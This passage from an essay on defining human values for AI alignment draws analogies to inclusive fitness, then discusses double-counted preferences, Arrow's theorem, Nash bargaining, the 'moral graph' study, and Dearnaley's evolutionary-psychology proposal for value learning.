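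Birch's position seems right. It lets biologists keep using inclusive fitness to interpret behaviour, and it explains why the 42% and 25% figures can both be correct. It also means that inclusive fitness is less of an all-purpose goal than discussions of AI suggest.

### Counting a wish twice

People care about what happens to others, so anyone who adds up their wishes faces a similar counting problem. Suppose an AI plans a weekend for Rosa, her two parents and her friend Tom. Rosa prefers the sea to the mountains by 4 points, and Tom prefers the mountains by 5. Rosa's parents have no preference of their own, but each cares half as much as Rosa does about her getting her wish, so each adds 2 points for the sea. The sea wins by 8 to 5, but half of its points come from Rosa's parents supporting a preference that was already counted. Tom's parents may care just as much about his wish, but the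 total leaves them out because they aren't on the trip.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called wishes about other people's lives "external preferences", and argued in the 1970s that including them in such a sum is a form of double counting. If the AI left them out, the mountains would win by 5 to 4.

This proposal to leave out external preferences has the same purpose as Hamilton's second step, which subtracts the help a bird receives and keeps her effects on her relatives. But the proposal instead removes people's concern for others and keeps what each person gets. That makes it closer to the biologists' other method, which counts each chick once, in the nest where it grew up, regardless of who helped.

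A biologist who counts chicks twice may forecast that a variant will spread and then watch it decline. An AI that chose the sea would see no such forecast fail, and it isn't clear that it would have made a mistake. If Rosa's parents will be miserable all weekend because she is, their misery is a separate harm, and it is fair to count it. But if they only think she should get what she wants, their points look more like extra votes for her.

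A ban on external preferences would also remove too much. It would discard a dying man's wish that someone look after his children, along with the sort of preference that worried Dworkin, such as a bigot's wish that a family of another religion be barred from buying the house next door. An AI could keep the kind wishes and drop the cruel ones, but its designer would then have to decide which are which.

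A precaution in Hamilton's third step carries over more easily. The elder sister's account includes half of her sister's extra chicks, but not half of her sister's inclusive fitness, which would include part of the elder's own and make the count circular. Suppose the sea gives Rosa 4 points of satisfaction directly, and she and her mother each also gain half of whatever satisfaction the other has. Rosa's 4 gives her mother 2, which gives Rosa another 1, and so on, for a combined total of 8. If each gained 90% of the other's satisfaction, the total would be 40, and at 100% it would have no limit. An AI can prevent this by tying the mother's concern only to the satisfaction Rosa gets directly from the sea.

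An AI that serves only Rosa's mother needs none of these corrections. Her wish for Rosa to be happy is one of her own values, and removing it would misdescribe her. As with the elder sister's choice, problems arise when we compare or add up different individuals' accounts. How much each person should count is a further question.

### Gene copies as a common currency

Hamilton's sum can add a bird's own chicks to her sister's because both carry copies of the same gene variants. These copies are the common unit for all the effects that count. Relatedness sets the rate for converting her sister's chicks into her own, whatever the bird feels about them. Suppose a gene variant makes her act as if each of her sister's chicks were worth 0.8 of her own. She will then raise one fewer chick to help her sister raise 1.5 more on average, because 0.8 × 1.5 is 1.2. But the true rate is 0.5, so the benefit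 is only 0.75 and the variant will become rarer. A biologist can therefore say that her behaviour uses the wrong rate.

Two half-sisters with the same mother have a relatedness of one quarter, but this is an average of one half for the genes a bird got from her mother and zero for those from her father. Selection on maternal genes can therefore favour a different amount of help than selection on paternal genes in the same bird. In some species, certain genes switch on or off depending on which parent they came from. Inclusive fitness has helped biologists explain why, still by counting gene copies on each side of the conflict between maternal and paternal genes.

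Engineers have applied inclusive fitness to artificial agents by choosing what to count in place of offspring. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives each agent a list of digits as its "genes". If two agents' lists match in three places out of four, each agent's reward is its own payoff plus three quarters of the other's. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) replaces offspring with the rate at which an agent completes tasks, and bases relatedness on the agents' tasks and goals.

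These designs can make machines cooperate, but they start with payoffs already in one unit, and the designer decides what counts as similar. The three-quarters figure is also not relatedness in Hamilton's sense. If two agents picked at random from the population typically agreed in three places, this pair would be no more similar than average, and their relatedness would be zero.

For human values, the hard part is finding a unit. Suppose Nadia discovers that her brother has been stealing from a pension fund. Justice to the pensioners favours reporting him, and loyalty favours silence. If she reports him, she will also lose the family dinners that are her main pleasure. To add up justice, loyalty and pleasure as Hamilton added chicks, an AI would need a unit common to all three.

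Pleasure is the oldest candidate for a common unit of value, but it probably can't measure everything Nadia cares about. If justice and loyalty mattered to her only for the pleasure they gave her, she should gladly take a drug that made her forget the pensioners and enjoy her dinners, and she would probably refuse it. Money is also a poor unit, because the amount she would pay for justice depends on how rich she is.

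Her choices are a more serious candidate. If Nadia's choices are consistent enough, a theorist can assign numbers to her options that reproduce them, and work out how much loyalty she gives up for a given amount of justice. This gives exchange rates between the two without assuming that they share a common substance. But, as with Anna's cigarettes, behaviour alone cannot show which choices are mistakes, whereas the bird's true rate of 0.5 held whatever the bird did. If Nadia keeps silent because she is afraid of her brother, the numbers will make it look as if she values loyalty highly. The brain must compare such options somehow, and Sotala's proposal to use its learned estimates of reward might reveal a common scale, but her fear would affect those estimates too.

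One could also measure justice and loyalty in gene copies, valuing each by how much it helped people's ancestors to leave descendants. That would give definite rates in principle, but they would be hard to accept. A brother has a relatedness of one half, and the pensioners, if they are strangers, have a relatedness of about zero, so by Hamilton's rates alone the pensioners' losses would not count. Woodford notes a disagreement about how far such reasoning can go. Darragh Hare and colleagues think inclusive fitness can help with ethical questions about the moral status of other species, while William FitzPatrick argues that evolutionary theory has only limited use in justifying altruistic values. Nadia's case supports FitzPatrick, because the theory may explain why she finds it so hard to report her brother but gives her no reason to ignore the people he robbed.

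People do compare justice with loyalty without a common unit. Nadia may be quite sure that three hundred pensions matter more than her dinners, and an AI could learn many judgements like this one. Those judgements would be enough to decide the clear cases but not others, such as a theft that cost each pensioner the price of a coffee. With a common unit, an AI could use the clear cases to work out the rest.

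Even with a common unit, the separate values might not add up to the total. The dinners are worth less to Nadia if stolen money pays for them, and her loyalty may count for less if her brother is relying on it to stay out of prison. A biologist can measure the sisters' 0.8 by counting chicks in pairs where both birds help, but nobody knows what to count in Nadia's case. Birch's point about small mutations partly addresses this problem. If an AI makes only small changes at a time, the changes interact only slightly, and rough exchange rates learned from Nadia's ordinary life may be good enough. Those rates would be much less reliable for an AI that rearranged her whole life at once.

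## Bacteria, trees and people: weighting many bearers into one target

Nadia had to weigh justice against loyalty. An AI that served both Nadia and her brother would also have to weigh her values against his. Fitness has many bearers too, so we might expect biologists to have a way of combining them.

A writer on LessWrong asked which species has won at evolution and got a different answer from each measure. A marine bacterium, *Pelagibacter communis*, won by number of individuals, with about 10²⁸ cells. Trees won by biomass, the total mass of living matter, and algae and grasses won by the flow of energy through organisms. The writer knew of no measure that put humans first but suspected that one existed. A commenter suggested the energy a species controls, including its power stations and engines.

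These figures are only partly right. *SAR11 clade dominates ocean surface bacterioplankton communities* (2002) estimates 2.4 × 10²⁸ cells for the whole SAR11 group, to which *Pelagibacter* belongs. Tucker, Freel and colleagues (2025), in *Habitat-specificity in SAR11 is associated with a few genes under high selection*, class SAR11 as an order, the same rank as the primates, and count 11 genera in just one of its four families. Biologists also disagree on how finely to divide it. *Natural variation in SAR11 marine bacterioplankton genomes inferred from metagenomic data* mentions speculation about hundreds or thousands of species, but favours perhaps a dozen types that matter to ocean ecology. If SAR11 were split into a thousand equally numerous species, each would have 2.4 × 10²⁵ cells, and some other microbe might then be the most numerous.

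The claim about trees is sounder. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimate that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants hold 450 billion tonnes, about 70% of it in stems and trunks. *The Woody Planet* estimates that trees make up about 60% of all biomass. Humans hold 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, about as much as termites. But "trees" includes thousands of species, so the group with the most biomass is again not a single species.

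For energy, Bar-On and colleagues report that plant life on land and in the sea is roughly equally productive, although life on land has about 80 times the biomass. Marine producers are tiny and multiply within days, which supports the claim about algae. The case for grasses is weaker, because forests also capture much of the energy on land. The balance is also shifting, since production rose on land between 2003 and 2021 while the ocean lagged behind, according to *Contrasting biological production trends over land and ocean* (2025). Some energy is also counted twice, because it flows through the grass and then through the cow that eats it.

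All these rankings also face Sotala's objection, in the comments on the post, that asking for the inclusive fitness of a whole species is a category mistake. Biologists could average fitness over all the members, but Sotala doubted this would be useful.

Arithmetic supports the objection. If the number of bacteria in the sea is steady, each cell leaves one surviving replacement on average, and so does each tree in a stable forest. Bacteria and trees therefore have the same average absolute fitness, regardless of their number or weight. What helps an individual may also harm its species, as with hawks among doves.

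The writer replied that the main point was how much the result depends on the weighting. The objection doesn't refute that point, which matters more for people than for plankton. A climate scientist who wants to know where carbon is stored has a good reason to weight by biomass. Someone who asks what "humanity" wants has to decide how much each person counts, and it is less clear what that decision could be based on.

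### One definition, conflicting goals

Suppose a population has three lineages of equal size, whose members leave 4, 2 and 0 offspring each. The average is 2, and dividing each number by it gives relative fitnesses of 2, 1 and 0. Their average is 1, and it would be 1 for any offspring counts, because each count is divided by the average count.

One lineage can gain relative fitness only if another loses it. Suppose members of the third lineage now start leaving 3 offspring each. The average rises to 3, and the relative fitnesses become 1.33, 0.67 and 1. The first two lineages have as many offspring as before, but the first lineage's share of the next generation drops from 67% to 44% and the second's from 33% to 22%.

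Yet all three lineages have the same definition of fitness. If we treat fitness as a goal, the single rule "increase your share" gives them three goals that cannot all be achieved, just as two chess players cannot both win their game. So a definition can pass the first of the four tests, by applying one rule to every bearer, and still give the bearers conflicting goals.

How far this carries over to values depends on where the conflict comes from. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization*, another forum post, questions whether selection always works on relative fitness, since the total amount of DNA on Earth can grow. A commenter replied that the original models use absolute fitness, and that relative fitness is another way of writing it when the population size is constant. On this view, lineages compete because food and space are limited, and dividing fitness by the average only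 describes the result.

People's values conflict less than relative fitnesses do. A woman's recovery from an illness doesn't make her neighbour sicker, and two people who both want honest friends can both have them. But people also want incompatible things from the same budget, law or piece of land.

Biologists never have to merge the lineages' goals into one. The botanist can report the three fitnesses separately. Averaging the absolute fitnesses would tell her how fast the whole population will grow, but not which lineage ought to do well. An AI that acts for several people at once has to combine what they want, not just list it.

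### Three siblings and a field

Petra, Hugo and Signe inherit a field and ask an AI to decide what to do with it. They could plant an orchard, keep the meadow or sell.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petra | Orchard | Meadow | Sale |
| Hugo | Meadow | Sale | Orchard |
| Signe | Sale | Orchard | Meadow |

Petra and Signe prefer the orchard to the meadow, Petra and Hugo prefer the meadow to a sale, and Hugo and Signe prefer a sale to the orchard. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, in a circle like that of Kerr's bacteria. The majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each sibling's own preferences are consistent.

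This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century pioneer of social choice theory, the study of how groups can reach decisions from their members' preferences. If the AI holds two votes in a row, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second, the order decides the outcome. If the first vote is orchard against meadow, the final result is a sale. If it is meadow against sale, the result is the orchard, and if it is sale against orchard, the result is the meadow. Any sibling who controls the order can therefore get their first choice.

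Three people who ranked three options at random would produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. Real preferences aren't random, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

A common way of training language models can hide such a cycle. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes how developers pay people to compare possible answers, then train a reward model to predict a single score for each answer. If the siblings did the comparing, two-thirds would prefer the orchard to the meadow, two-thirds the meadow to a sale, and two-thirds a sale to the orchard. No three scores can reproduce that pattern, because the orchard would have to score higher than itself. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three options the same score, so the scores don't distinguish the siblings' disagreement from indifference.

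### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. Suppose a finite group of at least two people rank three or more options, with ties allowed. Arrow looked for a rule that turns their rankings into one group ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the result must always be an ordering of the options and never a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives four further conditions:

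- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of coherent individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks any two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two.

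Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all of them.

Majority voting on each pair satisfies the four conditions, but it can produce a cycle, as in the siblings' case. A points system, such as the one Jean-Charles de Borda proposed, always gives an ordering but violates independence. Suppose five people give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Three of them rank orchard, meadow, sale, and the other two rank meadow, sale, orchard. The meadow wins by 7 points to the orchard's 6. If those two people now move the sale to last place, the orchard wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about orchard versus meadow. An AI that used this method could change the outcome by choosing which options with no chance of winning to include.

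The theorem shows only that every rule of this kind fails at least one condition for some set of rankings. Many sets cause no trouble. If the siblings only had to choose how many apple trees to plant, and each liked a number less the further it was from their favourite, majority voting would settle on the middle one of their favourite numbers. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black showed that they rule out majority cycles. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the rankings behind Condorcet's paradox are not single-peaked under any ordering of the options. An AI that serves the public can't assume that everyone's values can be arranged along one line.

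### What merging requires

Arrow's rule uses only rankings, so one solution is to give it more information. For example, the siblings could rate each option from 0 to 10.

| | Petra | Hugo | Signe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchard | 10 | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| Meadow | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Sale | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The orchard wins. But if Hugo cares about the field twice as much as his sisters do, his numbers should run from 0 to 20, and the meadow wins with 26. Hugo's choices would be the same on either scale, so watching him can't show which one is right. Giving everyone the same 0-to-10 scale assumes that the field matters equally to all three, which is probably false if Signe needs her share of the sale to pay for an operation. Hamilton could use relatedness to weigh one bird's chicks against another's, but we have nothing so definite for weighing Hugo's points against Signe's.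 Still, people make rough comparisons of this kind, and most would agree that an operation matters more than a view.

Bargaining avoids the comparison. In the mathematician John Nash's version, the AI works out how much each person gains over what they would have if talks failed, multiplies the gains together and picks the plan with the largest product. Suppose the siblings are considering two compromises:

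| | Petra's gain | Hugo's gain | Signe's gain | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant half, keep half as meadow | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 120 |
| Plant it all and sell the fruit | 8 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 96 |

Planting the whole field has the higher sum, but planting half has the higher product. If we double Hugo's numbers, planting half has the higher sum too, by 19 to 18. Both products double, so planting half still has the higher product. An AI that compares products therefore doesn't need to know how Hugo's scale compares with his sisters'.

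However, the result depends on what happens without a deal. If Petra could then graze her horses on the idle field, which is worth 5 to her, her gains from the two plans would shrink to 1 and 3. The products would become 20 and 36, and Petra would get the plan she prefers because she would lose less if there were no deal. Bargaining therefore favors people who already have an advantage. Klingefjord and colleagues add that it is hard to use with large groups, because the participants have to tell one another which trade-offs they would accept.

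The AI could also act only where people agree, as coherent extrapolated volition does. The three siblings don't all agree on the order of any two options, so the AI would leave the field as it is, which is Hugo's first choice. A looser version, called bridging, looks for statements supported by people who usually disagree. Anthropic used this approach in 2023 to collect principles for a language model from the public. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that it favours vague statements, such as that the AI "should always do the right thing". Petra and Hugo could both support that statement and still disagree about the field.

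Finally, each sibling could have a separate AI. This works well for choosing films or planning meals, where one person's choice hardly affects anyone else. But there is only one field, and the siblings' three loyal assistants would have to argue over it. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of political campaigns. If an AI faithfully helps one party win votes, competition may make it so persuasive that public debate gets worse for everyone.

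All of these methods also need a list of who counts. In the siblings' case, it might include their children, who will inherit whatever is left, and the walkers who use the path across the meadow. Weighting all members of society equally is attractive, but it is still a choice of weights, just as ranking species by cell count rather than by mass is a choice.

### The moral graph

Arrow's conditions allow a rule to use people's preferences but not their reasons for them. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that social choice needs more kinds of information. Klingefjord and colleagues try to supply some by asking people which values lie behind their preferences and how those values fit together.

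They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion is a value, because it expresses something the person cherishes.

The team tested the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. It has four steps:

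1. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, and someone wants to know what weapons the rioters of January 6 used.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked what the participant would pay attention to in answering. It turned the replies into a "values card", which the participant could correct.
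3. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and judged whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the team drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation.
4. The team ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links to them. If people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, some of A's support passes on to D.

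The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. In the homework case, participants thought that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because both are ways to foster a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity works better. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, which they saw as important in a different way.

About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well. A similar share thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, after seeing it beside one value that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. The method also seems to detect relevant experience. "Informed autonomy" was the most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank order as the team added more participants' judgements, but fell slightly when the team counted only direct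 votes.

The graph contained just one small cycle, which is encouraging for such divisive questions. But 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 arrows cover less than 3% of them, so many potential cycles could not have appeared. The team had asked GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and acknowledges that a convincing story might sway people. The method cannot resolve cycles, so the team ignored the arrows in the one it found and suggests handling others by voting or with separate personalised models.

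One of the published interviews shows how a conflict can disappear at an earlier stage. A Christian participant first called abortion murder, and the chatbot gave her a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, because she thought it wrong to encourage anyone in another religion. The chatbot assured her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the graph is meant to provide a shared target. She repeated that her value applied "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot then recorded it. Her card may describe what she cares about quite well, but it leaves out the part that would have put her in conflict with other people.

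So the moral graph looks most useful where people share an aim but disagree about how to achieve it. Its contexts also help where people seem to disagree only because they have different situations in mind. This study did not test whether a model trained on the graph behaves better.

### How developers handle disagreement

Later research has also looked for something richer than rankings. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that two common ways of representing values are inadequate, because preferences and utility functions leave out people's reasons, and free text, such as a list of principles, can mean almost anything. They propose "thick models of value", which give values more structure, and want to apply them to institutions as well as AI. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, likewise questions the assumption that a machine aligned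 with people's preferences is also aligned with their values. Li quotes a warning from Khan and colleagues that narrow experiments can give an incomplete picture of how well language models fit different cultures. The warning applies to the moral graph, which was built from three questions asked in one country.

The leading developers mostly rely on simpler rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. A business that builds a product on a model can overrule the product's users, within limits set by OpenAI. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a similar ranking, with Anthropic first, then businesses, then users, though it also protects some user interests that businesses cannot override.

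A strict ranking of people would satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, since the person at the top would always prevail. Such a ranking can still be reasonable for a product. A bank that deploys a chatbot has good reason to stop customers from using it to write poetry, and customers can go elsewhere. The ranking works because it is meant to settle who is in charge of the product, not whose values are better.

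Both documents take another approach when the public disagrees about politics or morals. By default, the model should describe the main views fairly and not push its own. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also favour conduct that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept, which is one way of limiting action to what people agree on. This approach suits a user who wants to understand the abortion debate and make up her own mind. It helps an AI managing the siblings' field much less, because after describing all three plans fairly, the AI must still decide whether to plant the trees.

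## A proposal to define human values as evolved adaptations

The three siblings disagree about the field, but they all enjoy fruit and open meadows, hate cheats, and would reject a plan that killed the other two. Roger Dearnaley, who worried that an AI could reshape the values it was meant to follow, argues that this kind of common ground can supply a definition of human values because it is a product of evolution. He published the argument on LessWrong in late 2025 as *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*.

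Dearnaley imagines that developers have built AIs that are nearly aligned and want to become fully aligned by studying what people value, which researchers call value learning. The AIs then ask what "human values" means. The best-known answer is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), but Dearnaley objects that nobody can tell whether CEV gives a definite result. As an AI imagines people knowing more and thinking longer, their wishes might converge, drift apart, or converge on different things depending on how the AI proceeds. Checking would take superhuman intelligence and enormous computing power. He prefers a definition from an established science that explains why people have their values and when those values lead them astray.

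He chooses the science of evolutionary psychology, which treats behaviour and feelings as products of natural selection. He defines human values as whatever adaptations people have "about outcome preferences", where an adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce. Examples he considers likely include a liking for flowers, seashores, honesty and temperatures around 75°F. Some adaptations serve a person and their relatives, such as wanting all the money in every bank in town, while others make group life possible, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to somebody else.

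This proposal takes the historical claim that selection produced human values and uses it to define them. Sweet food counts as something people value because a taste for it helped their ancestors, and it still counts after the taste has stopped being helpful. The proposal therefore differs from one to maximise fitness. It also differs from the argument by analogy, which borrows the form of the biologists' definition.

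Under this definition, AIs would know what to look for but would still have to discover what human values are. That would mean more or less solving evolutionary psychology for humans, along with a good deal of neurology and psychology. Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible hypotheses that are easier to invent than to test, but he still thinks the task is more tractable than settling the disputes of moral philosophy. If he is right, the proposal goes some way toward passing the third test, because whether a trait is an adaptation does not depend on what a designer would like.

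### A ranking with gaps

Dearnaley does not expect evolution to have ranked every outcome. He expects an approximate partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves other pairs unranked. Consider four possible futures for a town:

- Free: people live as they like, and neighbours seldom help one another.
- Close: neighbours help one another, and everyone obeys strict customs.
- Robbed: the same as Close, except that a gang takes half of everyone's food.
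- Dead: nobody is left alive.

Suppose that people's common intuitions put Close above Robbed and all three living towns above Dead, but do not settle how Free compares with Close or with Robbed. There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes from best to worst, and only three of them fit:

1. Free, Close, Robbed, Dead
2. Close, Free, Robbed, Dead
3. Close, Robbed, Free, Dead

The partial ordering therefore excludes 21 of the 24 rankings, but it does not determine whether Free is better than Close, which is the choice a real town is likely to face.

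A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it always produces a complete ranking. Scores of 10, 8, 3 and 0 for the four towns fit the partial ordering, and so do scores of 8, 10, 3 and 0. The function of a machine whose only goal is making paperclips does not fit, since it would rank Dead first if an empty town had room for more factories. Dearnaley would let an AI use any function that fits. He adds that the boundary is fuzzy, because some functions will strain people's intuitions so much that only some people would tolerate them.

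An unranked pair is different from a tie. If Free and Close were exactly equal, a slightly sunnier version of Free would beat Close. But someone torn between liberty and solidarity usually stays torn after such a small improvement. An AI that treated every unranked pair as a tie would let trivial advantages decide hard questions.

Dearnaley writes that, in engineering terms, "we still have a lot of good design choices left". Conditional values such as Ivo's could settle some of these choices once the AI knows a society's circumstances, but someone would have to make the rest without guidance from the definition. The definition provides clearer guidance on catastrophe. Since nearly everyone ranks extinction close to last among possible outcomes, and extinction is permanent, Dearnaley wants an AI to treat survival as a hard constraint, avoid irreversible choices, and pursue other goods only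 within those limits.

### Who belongs to the tribe

A beaver's dam serves the family of beavers that built it. Biologists count the dam as part of the beaver's extended phenotype, meaning the effects an organism's genes have outside its body. Dearnaley places AI in the same category, but argues that it should not serve only its makers and their relatives, because humans are social animals with an evolved sense of fairness, which researchers have also documented in other social primates. Group members respect one another's interests in return for the same respect. To a first approximation, then, an AI should count all members of society equally. Since society now spans the globe, that means every human being and, to some extent, cats and dogs.

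The last step is the weak one, because fairness evolved among people who knew one another. A commenter on the post called universalism "a late and strange development" and predicted that anyone who derived values from evolutionary psychology would end up favouring their own tribe. Dearnaley agreed that this was true on the savannah, but argued that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, intelligent people should define the tribe as roughly the whole species. He added that the inherited assumption that a tribe has only as many members as one person can know has been maladaptive for millennia. The commenter replied that technologically advanced tribes are destroying one another now.

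Dearnaley's advice is sensible, but following it means overriding an adaptation. The advice is based on the wish to survive and on facts about modern weapons. It also does not establish that foreigners and citizens count equally, because a country could take great care to avoid nuclear war while counting each foreigner as a tenth of a citizen.

Dearnaley similarly argues that the sympathy many people feel for a machine that talks like a person is a category error. In his view, moral concern evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, whose self-interest nobody could remove, whereas developers can in principle build an AI that wants only what is good for humans. A human mind copied into a computer would still count, since evolution shaped it. He also thinks the error could be fatal if it led people to give power to a badly aligned AI. Another commenter replied that a sentient being's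 suffering matters to them regardless of evolution, and that one can care about a dangerous being without giving it power over oneself. The commenter's sympathy is probably an evolved response too, but Dearnaley sets it aside because of its possible consequences.

### Sugar, cigarettes and adopted children

The proposal is attractive partly because it offers an account of how values go wrong. Humans evolved mainly as hunter-gatherers in Africa, and their environment has since changed faster than natural selection could adapt them to it. Evolutionary psychologists call this "mismatch". The standard example is the taste for sugar and fat, which was useful when both were scarce but now contributes to diabetes and heart disease.

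Evolutionary mismatch could help an AI understand Anna, who smokes and wants to quit. Her behaviour alone cannot show which of her cigarettes were mistakes, but evolutionary history offers some additional evidence. Her ancestors had no cigarettes, so an AI could infer, without observing her, that her craving is more likely to be a misfire of brain mechanisms that evolved for other purposes than an adaptation to smoking.

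But the same reasoning also applies to feelings that people don't want corrected. Suppose parental love responds to cues, such as caring for a baby every day, that in ancestral times nearly always meant the baby was a relative. A couple who adopt a stranger's child then respond to those cues in a case where selection did not favour the response. By the standard of fitness, their love is as much a misfire as Anna's craving. Anna would like an AI to help her overcome the craving, while the couple would be horrified if it offered to cure them. Mismatch can show that a feeling no longer serves its ancestral function, but not whether the feeling should be corrected.

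Dearnaley sees the difficulty and expects the AIs to raise it. They might ask whether to respect people's maladaptive values and let them eat themselves to death, or to serve the values people would have if they had evolved for modern life. They might also look for a compromise, or invent better weight-loss drugs so that the conflict disappears. He says evolutionary psychology does not really settle this, because its predictions are best when a species is in equilibrium with its environment. So he looks at what societies do, which is to leave people alone when little is at stake and add warning labels, nagging and shame as the stakes rise. Most people want some of this pressure because they like sugar but also want to stay alive.

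Dearnaley would bring back Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) where evolved values misfire badly and no easy fix exists. The AI would discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and "also were more evolved". He would extend this only "by a certain distance", not to the point where wishes finally converge or diverge. When a commenter said this seemed continuous with CEV rather than an alternative to it, Dearnaley agreed that his title was oversimplified. He sees the willingness to reflect on one's values as itself an adaptation, and thinks it is a mistake to treat it as the whole answer, as CEV does.

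This is a large concession. Dearnaley had objected that nobody knew whether CEV's process of reflection would settle. Stopping the process early avoids that problem, but someone then has to choose when to stop. He also expects that, as AI spreads, people will increasingly face situations unlike those they evolved for, so his proposal would rely on CEV for many of the most important decisions.

### What is left when people disagree

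In the longest of the other disputes under the post, a commenter said that an AI with human values might well be dangerous, because people fight over their values every day and those values include ambition, hierarchy and dominance. Dearnaley replied that serving a value is different from having it. For example, most people endorse a right not to be killed, especially in their own case. An aligned AI would endorse that right for humans but not claim it for itself.

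This answers the worry about copying, but an AI might still have to serve some people's desire to dominate others. Here Dearnaley relies on the limits of his definition, which covers only what the great majority of people have in common because they share the relevant genes, and gives no answer where they disagree. The commenter said he should then have called it "shared human value". The commenter also denied that human value in general could be equated with the good or the right, which must at a minimum be "something that allows you to make a decision".

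They also disagreed about how widely people share the same values. Dearnaley suggested that 96% to 98% of people might have the same inherited values while the rest carry different gene variants, but he had not said what should happen to the minority. The commenter thought that political values, which people cannot satisfy separately, split them closer to 50–50, and pointed out that people have different blood types despite sharing a common genome.

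The commenter's criticism seems right about decisions, though it does not make the definition useless. For the siblings' field, the common part of human values would stop an AI from poisoning the soil or cheating Signe out of her share. The AI would also know that people tend to like trees and open views, which would help it plan land for them. It could not, however, use these common values to choose between the orchard, the meadow and the sale. Like CEV, the definition guides an AI only where people agree, but the agreement comes from common ancestry rather than imagined reflection.

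### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

Anthropologists have some evidence about how much people agree. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested a theory that morality consists of solutions, some evolved and some invented, to problems of cooperation. They took seven such solutions from game theory, including Hamilton's work on kin and the hawk-dove game, and predicted that every culture would regard all seven as morally good.

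They searched an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, which the archive's compilers had selected to represent the world's regions. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained observer had lived there for more than a year. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read all of them and judged whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad, and a third reader who did not know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 that seemed relevant. Of the 962 judgements in the final set, 961 were positive.

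| Behaviour | Societies where it was called good, out of 60 | Positive paragraphs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 218 |
| Helping kin | 47 | 214 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 151 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 | 133 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 |

The only exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one report said people admired open theft as a display of dominance. Seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk also valued property.

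The gaps in the table do not mean that the other societies disapproved. Anthropologists had not written these reports to test the theory, and Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. The near-perfect score is also less surprising than it looks, because the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and many everyday words for cooperation, such as "loyalty" and "courage", already imply praise. Still, none of the 3,460 paragraphs described a society that despised helping relatives, and one would probably have shown up if it existed.

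The results are a problem for Dearnaley's principle of equality, because fairness, the value he relies on to extend concern to everyone, was by far the rarest. The method may partly explain this. Curry and colleagues counted as fairness only the division of a resource that people might otherwise fight over, not general praise for sharing, and the readers at first agreed about fairness little more often than chance would predict. A more serious problem is that a society can hold all seven values, as the study defined them, and still treat outsiders terribly. The coding scheme counted taking one's own group's side in a dispute, going to war to defend it and avenging a relative's death as forms of cooperation, and under property it listed not stealing "from your group at least".

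The study recorded only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it. The researchers had the impression that societies ranked the values differently, and that some put family ahead of the group while others did the reverse. They found 18 other cases in which the values conflicted, half of them between family and group. Commenting on the study, the philosopher David Wong recalled that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Nadia faces nearly the same problem with her brother and the pension fund. She, Confucius and Xunzi could agree on every value in the table and still disagree about what to do when two of those values conflict.

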